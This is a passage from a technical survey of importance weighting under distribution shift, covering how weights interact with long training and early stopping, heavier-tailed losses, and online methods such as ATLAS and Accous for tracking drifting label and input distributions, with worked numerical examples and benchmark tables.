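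Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove the general result for linear classifiers on separable data. For any weights between two positive constants, the direction of the parameters converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, which maximises the smallest margin for parameters of fixed length. Their bound on the remaining distance shrinks as 1/log t after t steps, so it only halves between a thousand steps and a million. The constant in the bound is smaller when the weights favour examples near the decision boundary. For nonlinear networks, they prove that the smallest margin approaches its maximum for any such weights as the penalty on the parameters goes to zero.

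They also argue that weights can improve generalisation in a finite run. Under covariate shift, with high probability, the test error of a network with H layers is at most

(1/n) Σ w(x_i) 1[m_i < γ] + C √(E_tr[w²]) / (γ H^((H−1)/2) √n)

plus smaller terms. Here w is the true density ratio, whatever weights training used, m_i is the margin after rescaling the parameters to length 1, C is the largest input norm and γ is any positive number. The second term contains √(E_tr[w²]/n), which is one over the square root of the effective sample size. If the network separates the data, setting γ to the smallest margin makes the first term zero, and the training weights then matter only through the size of that margin. A larger γ may give a lower bound if the examples with small margins also have small density ratios, and training with the density ratio encourages this. However, a lower upper bound does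 not guarantee a lower error.

Xu and colleagues also considered learning the weights together with the classifier by minimising the weighted loss. They conjectured that weights kept above a positive constant would eventually flatten out, and this happened in a small experiment. Their objective had no term for the error in the density ratio, so the finding does not carry over directly to the one-step method, whose objective has one.

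### Stopping early

If weights mainly affect the course of training rather than its final result, stopping early should preserve their influence. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the two common classes apart by step 40, common from rare classes by step 150, and the two rare classes apart only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class frequency, it learned all three distinctions by about step 70.

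A simplified model, in which each example's features can take any values, explains the order in which the network learns the classes. The time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the label matrix, and that strength grows with the square root of the number of examples. With a 10:1 imbalance, the network takes about 3.2 times as long to distinguish the rare classes as the common ones. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency make the two times equal, but the network reaches the same solution with or without them.

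Early stopping has the same drawback as the L2 penalty, since the stopping time determines how much the weights correct for the shift. One can choose the stopping time with a weighted validation score, but that score is noisy when the weights are uneven. Zhai and colleagues also point to benchmarks of real distribution shifts where reweighting methods did not significantly improve on unweighted training, even with early stopping.

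### A loss with a heavier tail

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the fading effect of weights to the exponential tail of cross-entropy and replace it with one that falls as 1/m^α for large margins m. If the example with one point per class uses the loss 1/m, each margin grows as the cube root of the product of its weight and the number of steps. The weights of 256 and 1 then keep the margins in a ratio of about 6.3 to 1, so the boundary stays at −0.73 however long training continues.

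The cube root also explains why their theory calls for unusually large weights. They study two classes with well-separated centres and far more input dimensions than examples. One class has τ times as many training examples as the other, but the two are equally common in the test data. The ordinary importance weight for the rare class would be τ times that for the common class, but their guarantee requires a ratio close to τ³. With a 10:1 imbalance, that is about 1,000 instead of 10. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe enough.

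They tested the loss on two tasks. The first was telling cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training set. The second was telling blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs (CelebA), where the proportions of four groups changed. The table gives mean test accuracy in per cent over ten runs. "Raised weights" are importance weights raised to the power 1.5 for CIFAR-10 and 2 for CelebA.

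| Training | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, heavier tail | CelebA, cross-entropy | CelebA, heavier tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted, full length | 60.5 | 56.4 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| Weighted, full length | 57.8 | 60.4 | 79.3 | 80.7 |
| Raised weights, full length | 57.4 | 63.0 | 78.7 | 82.7 |
| Weighted, stopped early | 62.5 | 63.4 | 84.9 | 84.0 |
| Raised weights, stopped early | 61.2 | 63.5 | 85.1 | 85.9 |

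Weights clearly helped with the heavier-tailed loss but not with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, however, the heavier-tailed loss with ordinary importance weights only matched unweighted cross-entropy. Improving on that required raising the weights to a power, which means they no longer represent the density ratio and adds another setting to tune. After tuning both the power and α, Wang and colleagues reached 67.3% accuracy, while a competing method that adjusts the network's outputs by class reached 69.3%.

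On CelebA, early stopping helped at least as much as the new loss. But the comparison has no unweighted run with early stopping, so some of that gain may not come from the weights.

### Weights that reach zero

The theorems on fixed end points require positive weights. Under label noise, the true weights of mislabelled images are zero, so the wrong labels contribute nothing to the weighted objective.

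In the linear example, suppose the second example has a wrong label, −1, and a weight of zero. Starting from zero, the parameters remain multiples of (1, 0, 1) and end at (0.5, 0, 0.5), so the model predicts 0.5 for the second input instead of −1. If the weights are instead 0.999 on the first example and 0.001 on the second, training eventually fits the wrong label, but takes more than a thousand times as long to do so as to fit the first label. In a run of ordinary length, a weight close to zero therefore prevents the model from fitting the wrong label almost as well as a weight of zero does.

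Dynamic weighting seems to benefit from this exception. Fang and colleagues report that both the original method and the Kullback–Leibler variant of the accelerated one gave near-zero weights to mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. The kernel variants can produce weights of exactly zero, because they only require weights to be non-negative. The Kullback–Leibler variant computes each weight as a sum of Gaussian functions, which can be tiny but is always positive, so its success probably also depends on training ending before the network fits the mislabelled images. These results therefore do not show that moderate positive weights, such as those for label shift, would still have an effect after long training.

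Random weights are harder to explain in this way, because they leave out different examples each time and no example permanently. In the linear model, even random weights lead to the usual solution if the training loss reaches zero. Their gain on CIFAR-10 must come either from training that doesn't fit all the wrong labels or from something the linear theory doesn't cover.

Subsampling also gives the discarded examples zero weight, which may be why it worked for Byrd and Lipton when weighting did not. In the CelebA experiment by Wang and colleagues, the four groups had 1,446, 1,308, 468 and 33 training images. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest raised accuracy on the worst group to 72.1%, compared with 43.1% for weighted cross-entropy and 53.3% for the heavier-tailed loss. The subsampling result had a standard error of 8.6 points, probably because so few images remained. On CIFAR-10,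 subsampling reached only 58.5%, less than unweighted training.

### Training that does not fit its data

Many practical training runs never fit every example. One common method keeps a trained network fixed and retrains only its last layer, which has far fewer parameters. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study this case with d features and n examples, where d is smaller than n and the classes overlap. They assume normally distributed features and squared loss, and let d and n grow in proportion. If the rare class has a share π of the data and d/n is less than 2π, the two classes have equal error when the relative weight of the rare class is

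(1 − π)/π + ( (1 − π)/π − 1 ) · (d/n) / (2π − d/n)

The first part of the formula is the usual importance weight for a balanced test set, and the second part corrects for the limited number of examples. With π = 0.2 and one feature for every five examples, the usual weight is 4 and the formula gives 7.

The table applies their equations to these values, with each class centre two standard deviations from the midpoint. The last column is the error on a test set with equal classes.

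| Weight of rare class | Error, rare class | Error, common class | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4% | 1.7% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 5.7% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

Here the weights do change the final model. The ordinary importance weight gives the lowest average error of the three, which it is meant to reduce. The larger weight slightly reduces the worse of the two class errors, which Stromberg and colleagues chose to target, but raises the average error back to its unweighted level. If d/n exceeds 2π, no weight can make the two class errors equal.

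Preference tuning of language models is a less clear-cut case. The training data are pairs of responses to a prompt, labelled with the one people preferred. A common method, direct preference optimisation, increases the probability of preferred responses relative to a fixed reference model. The ratio in its objective compares two models, so it is not an importance weight for distribution shift. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) lists methods that weight individual tokens or correct preference data for a shift at deployment. Fang and colleagues cite a 2025 extension of dynamic weighting to language-model alignment.

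The objective of direct preference optimisation is a logistic loss on pairs of responses, so it has the same exponential tail as cross-entropy. But the interpolation argument fails when people disagree about the same pair. Suppose one group of users always prefers response A and casts 80% of the votes in the training data, another group always prefers B, and the two groups are equally common in deployment. No model can fit both votes on the same pair. Unweighted training gives an implied probability of 0.8 that A is better, while weighting the two groups by 0.625 and 2.5 gives 0.5, regardless of model size or training time. If each prompt appears only once, though, a large enough model can fit every vote, and the influence of the weights again depends on when training stops.

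## Distributions that keep changing

The corrections so far assume a single, fixed test distribution. A spam filter, for example, may run for years while the mail keeps changing. In principle it could be retrained every day with weights estimated from that day's mail, but one day's mail may be too small a sample, and earlier mail may come from a different distribution.

Studies of this problem usually divide time into rounds. A method starts with a large labelled training set. In each round t = 1, …, T, it receives a few unlabelled inputs from a test distribution p_t and must supply a predictor f_t for that round. The predictor's test risk R_t(f_t) is its expected loss under p_t. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of wildlife monitoring. Sensors record passing animals, the mix of species changes with the season and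 place, and nobody can label the recordings in time.

### Dynamic regret

Dynamic regret compares the method with the best model for each round:

Σ_t R_t(f_t) − Σ_t min_f R_t(f)

where the minimum runs over the model class. The older measure, static regret, compares the method with the best single model for all rounds together, which is a weak standard when the distribution moves. Suppose the mean label alternates between 0 and 1 from round to round, and the model must predict a constant with squared error. The best single constant is 0.5, which has an excess error of 0.25 in every round. A method that always predicts 0.5 has a static regret of zero but a dynamic regret of 0.25T.

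No method can keep dynamic regret low against arbitrary changes, so the guarantees depend on the total amount of shift. For label proportions, this is

V_T = Σ_{t≥2} Σ_k | p_t(y = k) − p_{t−1}(y = k) |

If the share of spam rises steadily from 10% to 50%, V_T is 0.8 (0.4 for spam and 0.4 for other mail), whether the rise takes ten rounds or ten thousand. If the share instead jumps between 10% and 50% every 100 rounds, V_T reaches about 79 in 10,000 rounds.

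### Label proportions from a confusion matrix

Under label shift, the weights depend only on the label proportions, but these can't be counted directly in the test data because the test inputs are unlabeled. Black-box shift estimation gets the proportions from the mistakes of an existing classifier. Lipton, Wang and Smola developed it for modern machine learning in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), and later learned that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966.

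Let ŷ be the classifier's prediction for x. Label shift leaves p(x | y) unchanged, and ŷ depends on x alone, so p(ŷ | y) doesn't change either. The law of total probability then gives

p_te(ŷ = i) = Σ_j C_ij p_te(y = j), where C_ij = p_tr(ŷ = i | y = j)

C is the classifier's confusion matrix, which one can estimate from held-out labelled training data. The left side is the share of test inputs that the classifier assigns to class i. Solving these linear equations gives the class proportions in the test data, and dividing them by the training proportions gives the weights.

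For example, suppose the training data are balanced and the classifier is right on 90% of positives and 80% of negatives. If the share of positives after deployment is q, the classifier labels a share 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.7q of the inputs positive. If it labels 34% positive, then q = 0.2. The weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for positives and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for negatives.

The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or give calibrated probabilities, and the number of inputs per example doesn't matter. But the method requires label shift, training examples from every class that occurs in use, and an invertible confusion matrix. The matrix is not invertible if the classifier cannot tell two classes apart. In binary classification, this means it labels positives and negatives "positive" at the same rate.

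Lipton and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pneumonia detector trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it labels 5% of X-rays positive, and they suspect that the true rate is even higher. Suppose the detector finds half of the cases and raises a false alarm for 0.05% of healthy patients. In August it would have labelled about 0.1% of patients positive, which matches the true rate, but in January the true rate would be 9.9%, about twice the share it labels positive.

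A nearly uninformative classifier makes the estimate very noisy. With 20 test inputs, the observed share of 0.34 has a standard error of about 0.11. Dividing by 0.7 raises this to 0.15 for the estimate of q, which is nearly as large as q itself. If the classifier were right on only 60% of each class, the divisor would be 0.2 and the standard error 0.56. The error bound of Lipton and colleagues has the same structure for k classes. With n labelled examples and m test inputs, with high probability,

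‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ²) · ( ‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m )

Here c is a constant and σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of joint probabilities p_tr(ŷ = i, y = j). A smaller σ means the matrix is closer to being non-invertible. σ is at most the rarest class's share of the training data, and it reaches that maximum when the classifier is perfect. With 100 equally common classes, 1/σ² is therefore at least 10,000.

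*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a version that averages predicted probabilities instead of counting predicted classes. This helps with the spam filter that looks only for the word "prize". Its average predicted probability of spam was 46% in the new inbox, where the true share was 10%. The average would be 54.8% for an inbox of pure spam and 45.2% for one without spam, so solving the equation recovers the 10% exactly in a large enough sample. Maximum likelihood is an alternative. It finds the class proportions that make the test inputs most probable, but it treats the classifier's probabilities as the true ones.

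If a stream supplies 20 inputs per round, the two-class example needs about 1,150 inputs, or 57 rounds, to reduce the standard error to 0.02. This works only if the share of positives stays nearly constant over those rounds.

### Continuous labels

In regression, the weight w(y) is a function and not a short list of numbers. The linear equations become the integral equation

p_te(x) / p_tr(x) = ∫ w(y) p_tr(y | x) dy

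The equation is ill-posed, meaning that very different functions w can produce almost the same left side. Suppose x equals y plus normal noise with variance 1, and the test density of y contains a small ripple with a wavelength of about 1.6. The noise smooths the ripple, making it about 3,000 times smaller in the density of x. Recovering w means undoing this by multiplying by about 3,000, which magnifies the sampling error by the same factor.

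*ReTaSA* (2024) solves the equation with a regularised linear system. *Learning under Target Shift* uses one kernel for inputs and another for labels. It looks for a function w in the label kernel's class that makes the weighted training inputs resemble the test inputs, and penalises functions with a large norm. If the true ratio has smoothness index ι, the error, measured in the kernel's norm, shrinks as n^(−ι/(2ι+2)), and no method can improve on this rate under the same assumptions. At ι = 1, halving the error takes 16 times as much data. With enough data to estimate the ratio, weighted regression reaches the same rate as ordinary kernel regression without shift. Otherwise the error in the ratio dominates. Both methods handle a single shift, so a stream with continuous labels would also need a way to pool rounds.

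### ATLAS

Bai and colleagues handle drifting label proportions with a method called ATLAS, for "Adapting To LAbel Shift". Under label shift, the test risk in round t is

R_t(f) = Σ_k p_t(y = k) R^k(f)

where R^k(f) is the expected loss on class k, which stays the same in every round. The labelled training data give an estimate of each R^k, and black-box shift estimation gives the proportions. Putting the two together is the same as computing the weighted loss on the training set with the current class weights.

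This estimate R̂_t is unbiased for a predictor chosen before the round if the training set is large enough to determine C and the class losses exactly. A smaller training set adds a bias of order 1/√n. In the two-class example with 20 inputs per round, the classifier labels three or fewer inputs positive in about 5% of rounds. The estimated share of positives is then negative, so the estimated risk falls as the loss on positives rises. Setting negative shares to zero would avoid this but would make the estimated share too high on average, so Bai and colleagues keep the negative values. The estimated risk may then be non-convex in a single round, but their proofs only require its expectation to be convex, which holds if the loss is convex in the model's parameters.

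Full weighted training in every round would be expensive, so the method takes one gradient step per round:

θ_{t+1} = Π[ θ_t − η ∇R̂_t(θ_t) ]

where θ_t holds the parameters, η is the step size and Π moves the result back into the allowed set if it has left it.

The right step size depends on the speed of the shift. According to Sugiyama, a small step preserves the previous classifier when the shift is slow, but a fast shift requires quick updates. For a numerical example of this trade-off, suppose a simpler procedure tracks the share of positives by moving its current value a fraction η of the way towards each round's estimate, which has a standard error of 0.15.

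| η | Standard error of the tracked share | Rounds to cover 90% of a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 229 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 10 |

The small step is clearly better if the share never changes. But if the share jumps every 100 rounds, a tracker with η = 0.01 covers only 63% of the distance to the new value before the next jump.

The regret bound for gradient steps with a fixed η has the same trade-off. Up to constants, the expected dynamic regret is at most

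ηT + 1/η + √( V_T T / η )

The first term increases with the step size because each step follows a noisy estimate. The last term is the regret from reacting too slowly. Unless there is almost no shift, the best η is proportional to (V_T / T)^(1/3) and gives a regret of order V_T^(1/3) T^(2/3). In the inbox that jumps every 100 rounds, V_T is 99 times as large as in the one that changes steadily, so the best step is about 4.6 times as large.

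Nobody knows V_T in advance, and it can't be observed later either, because the true label proportions stay hidden. ATLAS therefore runs several copies of the gradient method side by side, each with twice the step size of the previous one. For 10,000 rounds it needs nine copies. It averages their parameters, giving copy i a weight proportional to

exp( −ε Σ_{s<t} R̂_s(θ_{s,i}) )

where θ_{s,i} holds the parameters of copy i in round s. The copies with the lowest total estimated risk so far get the most weight, and ε controls how quickly the weights respond.

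ATLAS matches the rate of the best fixed step size without knowing V_T, and no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. The average regret per round is of order (V_T / T)^(1/3), so if the total shift is fixed, halving the average regret takes eight times as many rounds. If the proportions keep changing at a steady pace, V_T grows in proportion to T and the bound on the average never shrinks. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proves that persistent shifts make dynamic regret grow linearly, and that the lack of labels adds its own cumulative penalty. It also notes that dynamic regret controls only average performance. A pneumonia detector that fails completely for the first ten days of every outbreak could still have a low average regret over several years.

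### Results with drifting label proportions

Bai and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds of 100 synthetic inputs each. The label proportions changed linearly over the whole run, switched back and forth at regular intervals (square), followed a sine wave or flipped at random times. The table shows the average error in per cent. The single gradient method used a step proportional to 1/√T, which suits a nearly constant distribution. The method in the second row, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2021, reweights the initial classifier's outputs with the average of all past estimates of the proportions.

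| Method | Linear | Square | Sine | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial classifier, unchanged | 7.87 | 7.87 | 7.34 | 7.79 |
| Reweighting by average of all history | 4.70 | 6.50 | 6.36 | 6.60 |
| Gradient steps, one step size | 5.35 | 6.17 | 6.37 | 5.46 |
| ATLAS | 5.44 | 4.27 | 5.75 | 4.04 |

ATLAS had a clear advantage under the faster shifts. Under the linear shift, it was slightly worse than a single small step, and simple averaging beat both. As intended, ATLAS gave more weight to the copies with small steps when the proportions changed slowly, and to those with larger steps when the change was fast.

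On six benchmark data sets with ten inputs per round, the differences were smaller. For CIFAR-10 with random flips, the error was 20.8% for the initial classifier, 15.9% for a single small step and 15.0% for ATLAS. With a linear shift, the errors were 20.8%, 15.5% and 15.8%, in the same order. In a test with a real shift, which used phone sensor recordings of six kinds of movement, ATLAS and its extension had the lowest errors throughout.

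The extension, ATLAS-ADA, also guesses the next round's label proportions. For example, if the proportions repeat every 40 rounds, those from 40 rounds ago are a good guess. After the usual gradient step, each copy adjusts its parameters again, towards values that would do well under the guess. The regret is then of order (V_T G_T T)^(1/3), where G_T measures how far the guesses are from the estimates. G_T is at most proportional to T, so even with bad guesses the rate is no worse than the original, apart from constants.

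With one input per round, the best guesses came from clustering past label proportions, which lowered the error on synthetic data under random flips from 5.55% to 4.69%. With 100 inputs per round, using the current round's unlabelled inputs worked better and lowered the error from 4.04% to 3.19%. The regret theorem assumes the guess is independent of the current inputs, so it doesn't seem to cover this variant.

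### Reweighting the outputs

ATLAS needs a convex loss, which in practice means training a linear model or the last layer of a network. Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, instead leave the initial classifier alone and correct its outputs. If f₀(y | x) is the probability that it gives to class y, the corrected probability is proportional to

f₀(y | x) · p̂_t(y) / p_tr(y)

where p̂_t(y) is the current estimate of the class's share. This works with any classifier that outputs probabilities, including random forests. It also avoids the problem of weights fading during long training, because the correction comes after training. But the probabilities must be reasonably accurate, and Baby and colleagues calibrate them on held-out data first.

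The remaining task is to track the label proportions. The estimate from one round is unbiased, but its variance is the same in every round, so using it directly gives a total squared error proportional to T. Baby and colleagues combine running averages that start at different times, giving more weight to long averages in stable periods and to short ones after a change. They obtain the same V_T^(1/3) T^(2/3) rate as ATLAS without assuming convexity, and prove a matching lower bound.

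These experiments used less held-out labelled data than those of Bai and colleagues. ATLAS needs this data for both its gradient steps and the confusion matrix. The table shows error rates in per cent over 1,000 rounds of ten inputs each, with proportions that flipped at random times.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | EuroSAT | arXiv papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial classifier, unchanged | 16 | 15 | 13 | 23 |
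| ATLAS | 13 | 12 | 10 | 21 |
| Reweighting by average of all history | 11 | 8.5 | 10 | 20 |
| Reweighting by tracked proportions | 10 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 19 |
| Reweighting by true proportions | 5.4 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 7.7 |

With little held-out data, even the average of all history did at least as well as ATLAS. Better tracking reduced the error by at most about another point, while knowing the true proportions would have reduced it by several more. The limit is how much information ten unlabelled inputs per round provide. When Baby and colleagues used more held-out data, the error of tracked reweighting barely changed and the other methods improved.

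Baby and colleagues also consider streams in which the true labels arrive after each prediction. In this setting, the method retrains on all past examples, weighting an example of class y from round s by p̂_t(y) / p̂_s(y). Its guarantee has the same V_T^(1/3) T^(2/3) term. Another version keeps training one model on class-balanced samples of the past data and reweights the model's outputs. It was competitive with full retraining and took between a fifth and a fifteenth of the computation.

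### Density ratios for drifting inputs

Tracking is harder under covariate shift because the weight is a function of x rather than one number per class. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation*, consider speaker identification, where a voice changes with the speaker's health and mood and with the recording conditions. They assume p(y | x) never changes and no weight exceeds a fixed bound. They also assume a misspecified predictor, since a rich enough model with unlimited training data would not need weights.

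The ATLAS approach doesn't carry over directly, because it relies on unbiased weights. Black-box shift estimation supplies these by solving linear equations, but the usual density-ratio estimators minimise a loss, and the minimiser for a small sample is generally biased. The loss itself, however, has an unbiased estimate. In the notation of the Bregman framework, the loss of a candidate ratio g in round t is

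L_t(g) = E_tr[ g F′(g) − F(g) ] − E_t[ F′(g) ]

where E_t is the expectation over that round's test inputs. The first expectation uses the large training set and doesn't depend on the round. The second is a plain average over test inputs, so even a single input gives an unbiased, though noisy, estimate of it.

Let w_t be the true ratio in round t. The difference L_t(g) − L_t(w_t) is the Bregman divergence from w_t to g, so the sum of these differences over all rounds is a dynamic regret, with the true ratios as the moving standard of comparison. Ratio estimation thus becomes an online learning problem. If F is strongly convex with constant μ, meaning that its second derivative is at least μ, the estimates g_t satisfy

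(1/T) Σ_t E_tr[ |g_t − w_t| ] ≤ √( 2 · regret / (μT) )

The average error of the weights in turn limits how far the weighted predictor can fall short of the best model in its class.

Zhang and colleagues apply this with the logistic loss and a ratio of the form exp(−θ · φ(x)), where φ(x) is a list of fixed features, for example from a trained network. Their method, Accous, keeps several ratio estimators that learn from stretches of the stream with lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In round 100, seven estimators are active. One has been learning since round 64, three since round 96, and three have just started. A second algorithm combines their parameters according to past performance. Estimators with longer histories are less noisy but adapt more slowly after a change. In every round, Accous then trains the predictor on the whole labelled set with the new weights, so it lacks the computational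 advantage of ATLAS.

With n labelled training examples, the predictor's average excess risk is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

n^(−1/2) + max( (V_T / T)^(1/3), T^(−1/2) )

where V_T now adds up the changes in the input density. The part due to shift has the same rate as for ATLAS. Zhang and colleagues give evidence that hardly any improvement is possible, even if the true labels arrive after each prediction.

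The constants can make the bound loose. For the logistic loss, μ is 1/(β + β²) if the weights can be as large as β. At β = 10, μ is 1/110, and the bound on the weight error is about 15 times the square root of the average regret. The theorem also requires the true ratio to have the assumed exponential form in every round, which may not hold for real data.

In the experiments, the test inputs came from a mixture of two fixed distributions whose proportions changed over time. Each round supplied five inputs. The table shows errors in per cent when the proportions switched at regular intervals. The second row gives the best result among four ratio estimators that used only the current round: kernel mean matching, KLIEP, uLSIF and logistic regression.

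| Method | Diabetes | Breast | MNIST–SVHN digits | CIFAR-10–CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial predictor, unchanged | 37.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 34.8 |
| Weights from current round only | 37.0 | 6.5 | 10.2 | 33.6 |
| Weights from all history | 39.2 | 4.7 | 13.7 | 32.6 |
| Accous | 36.5 | 3.7 | 9.5 | 31.1 |

Using all the history was worse than not adapting at all on two of the four data sets. Accous had the lowest error on each, but the diabetes results varied between runs by more than five points, far more than the differences between methods. Under a slow linear shift, using all the history gave a lower error than Accous on the breast data (3.6% compared with 4.6%).

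A more realistic test used American high-school yearbook portraits. The photographs from before 1945 were the labelled set, and the later ones, up to 2013, arrived in chronological order, ten per round. The estimator that used all the past data worked well at first but got worse after about 400 rounds, as hairstyles and clothes became less like those in the early pictures. Accous had the lowest error of the methods tested.

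### Work since 2025

The theory for ratio estimation may improve for models with many features. Earlier regret bounds for losses such as the logistic and squared loss grew with the number of features d as d^(10/3). *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (Zhang, Zhao and Sugiyama, 2025) reduces this to d, which for ten features means a factor of 10 instead of about 2,150. The method keeps a probability distribution over parameters and mixes in a little of the starting distribution after every update, so it can recover quickly when the best parameters change. Unlike the analysis of Accous, the proof doesn't need the comparison models to be exactly right. However, the proof covers streams where the learner observes the loss function after each prediction, and a fast implementation for the logistic loss remains an open problem.

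Other work tries to adapt with less computation. *Fed-ADE* (2026) studies many devices that each adapt a model to their own unlabelled data. Each device uses a single step size instead of ATLAS's pool, and raises or lowers it according to an estimate of how much the device's data have just shifted. The regret bound has the familiar form S^(1/3) T^(2/3), but S is the total of these estimated shifts, so the bound is only as informative as the estimates are accurate.

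*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) tracks label proportions with an online version of expectation–maximisation, a standard algorithm for maximum likelihood estimation with missing data. It adjusts a prior distribution over the proportions as data arrive, which should help when the test classes are very uneven. The update after each input takes time proportional to the number of classes, whereas the batch version goes through all the test inputs in every iteration.

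All these methods adapt to whatever data arrives, which can be a weakness. In the slides *Transfer Learning* (2023), Sugiyama warns that updating a system immediately is dangerous because the new data may be malicious, and suggests daily, weekly or monthly updates instead. A spammer could, for example, send thousands of harmless messages to lower the estimated share of spam before the real campaign starts. Waiting gives people time to inspect the data but slows adaptation.

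### The type of shift stays fixed

ATLAS and Accous let the amount of shift vary freely, but each assumes that the shift is always of one type. When that assumption fails, the updates can make the predictor worse.

Suppose the classifier that is right on 90% of positives and 80% of negatives is a spam filter, with spam as the positive class. Half of the mail is still spam, but spammers have changed their wording and the filter now recognises only 60% of spam. It labels 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 40% of the mail as spam. Black-box shift estimation, still using the old confusion matrix, estimates the spam share as (0.4 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) ≈ 29%. Training with weights based on this estimate therefore gives spam less weight, even though the filter now misses more of it.

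*Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation* (2024) weakens the assumption a little, requiring only that some unknown features of the input keep the same distribution within each class. It tries to find these features by continuing to train the network on tasks that need no labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. This doesn't help either if the new wording changes every useful feature.

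Methods for drifting inputs can fail if p(y | x) changes. Suppose users no longer want newsletters, as in the earlier example, and newsletters make up a tenth of the mail. The distribution of emails is unchanged, so V_T is zero, the true density ratio is 1 everywhere, and Accous correctly makes no adjustment. Under its guarantee, the average excess risk should shrink towards zero as the rounds and the training data accumulate. But the filter misclassifies an additional 10% of the mail in every round, however many unlabelled emails arrive. The simulations by Zhang and colleagues used the same labelling function throughout, so they could not reveal this failure.

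Labels that arrive after each prediction would reveal the error within a few rounds. *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* (2025) relies on such feedback. It runs copies of any online learning algorithm on different stretches of the past and merges their predictions, which consistently outperformed the original algorithm on several real data sets. It leaves streams with limited feedback to future work. Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest studying joint shift with a few labelled examples from the stream.

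## Joint shift and the limits of unlabelled test data

When both inputs and labels may change, the importance weight is the product of an input ratio and a labelling ratio:

w(x, y) = [ p_te(x) / p_tr(x) ] · [ p_te(y | x) / p_tr(y | x) ]

Unlabelled test inputs are draws from p_te(x), so together with the training inputs they determine the input ratio. The labelled training set determines p_tr(y | x), the denominator of the labelling ratio, but the numerator, p_te(y | x), is still unknown. For any rule q(y | x) that assigns probabilities to the labels of each input, the joint distribution p_te(x) q(y | x) has p_te(x) as its distribution of inputs, because the label probabilities add up to 1 at every x. A batch of unlabelled inputs is therefore equally probable under every such rule. A larger batch improves the estimate of p_te(x) but gives no information about which rule is the true p_te(y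 | x).

Methods that use only unlabelled test inputs have to make an assumption about the labelling ratio. Covariate shift assumes it is 1. Label shift assumes the whole weight depends only on y, so the labelling ratio must equal p_te(y) / p_tr(y) divided by the input ratio.

### Two explanations of the same inputs

Suppose x is the result of a screening test and y records whether the patient has the disease, both coded 0 or 1. In the training data, half the patients have the disease, and x matches y 80% of the time in each class. Half the results are therefore positive. After deployment, the share of positive results rises to 68%.

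Under covariate shift, the probability of disease is still 0.8 after a positive result and 0.2 after a negative one. The share of patients with the disease is then 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 60.8%. Under label shift, the test still detects 80% of cases and raises a false alarm for 20% of healthy patients. If q is the new share of patients with the disease, 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.68, which gives q = 80%. Half of the 32% of patients who test negative are now ill, because the test misses 20% of cases and 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of all patients.

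| | Training | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with the disease | 50% | 60.8% | 80% |
| P(y = 1 given x = 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| P(y = 1 given x = 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Weight of x = 1, y = 1 | 1 | 1.36 | 1.6 |
| Weight of x = 1, y = 0 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.4 |
| Weight of x = 0, y = 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| Weight of x = 0, y = 0 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.4 |

Both sets of weights raise the share of positive results in the training data from 50% to exactly 68%, so comparing the weighted training inputs with the test inputs can't show which set is right. The choice still affects treatment. If missing a case is three times as harmful as treating a healthy patient, a doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease exceeds 0.25. That means treating only patients with a positive result under covariate shift, but all patients under label shift.

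Unlabelled inputs can sometimes rule out label shift. In this example, no mixture of the two classes produces more than 80% positive results, so a share of 90% would prove that something besides the class proportions had changed. Unlabelled inputs can't rule out covariate shift in the same way, because covariate shift allows p_te(x) to be any distribution that the training inputs cover. Even when label shift fits the inputs, that doesn't prove it occurred. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, notes that estimates under the two assumptions tend to differ conspicuously and that choosing between the assumptions requires outside information, such as whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs.

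### Impossibility theorems

Even if p(y | x) really is unchanged, that may not be enough. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied learners that receive labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, and asked which of three premises guarantee a low test error:

- Covariate shift holds.
- The input distributions are close. The measure of distance is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any region where two predictors in the model class disagree.
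- Some predictor in the model class has a low error on both distributions.

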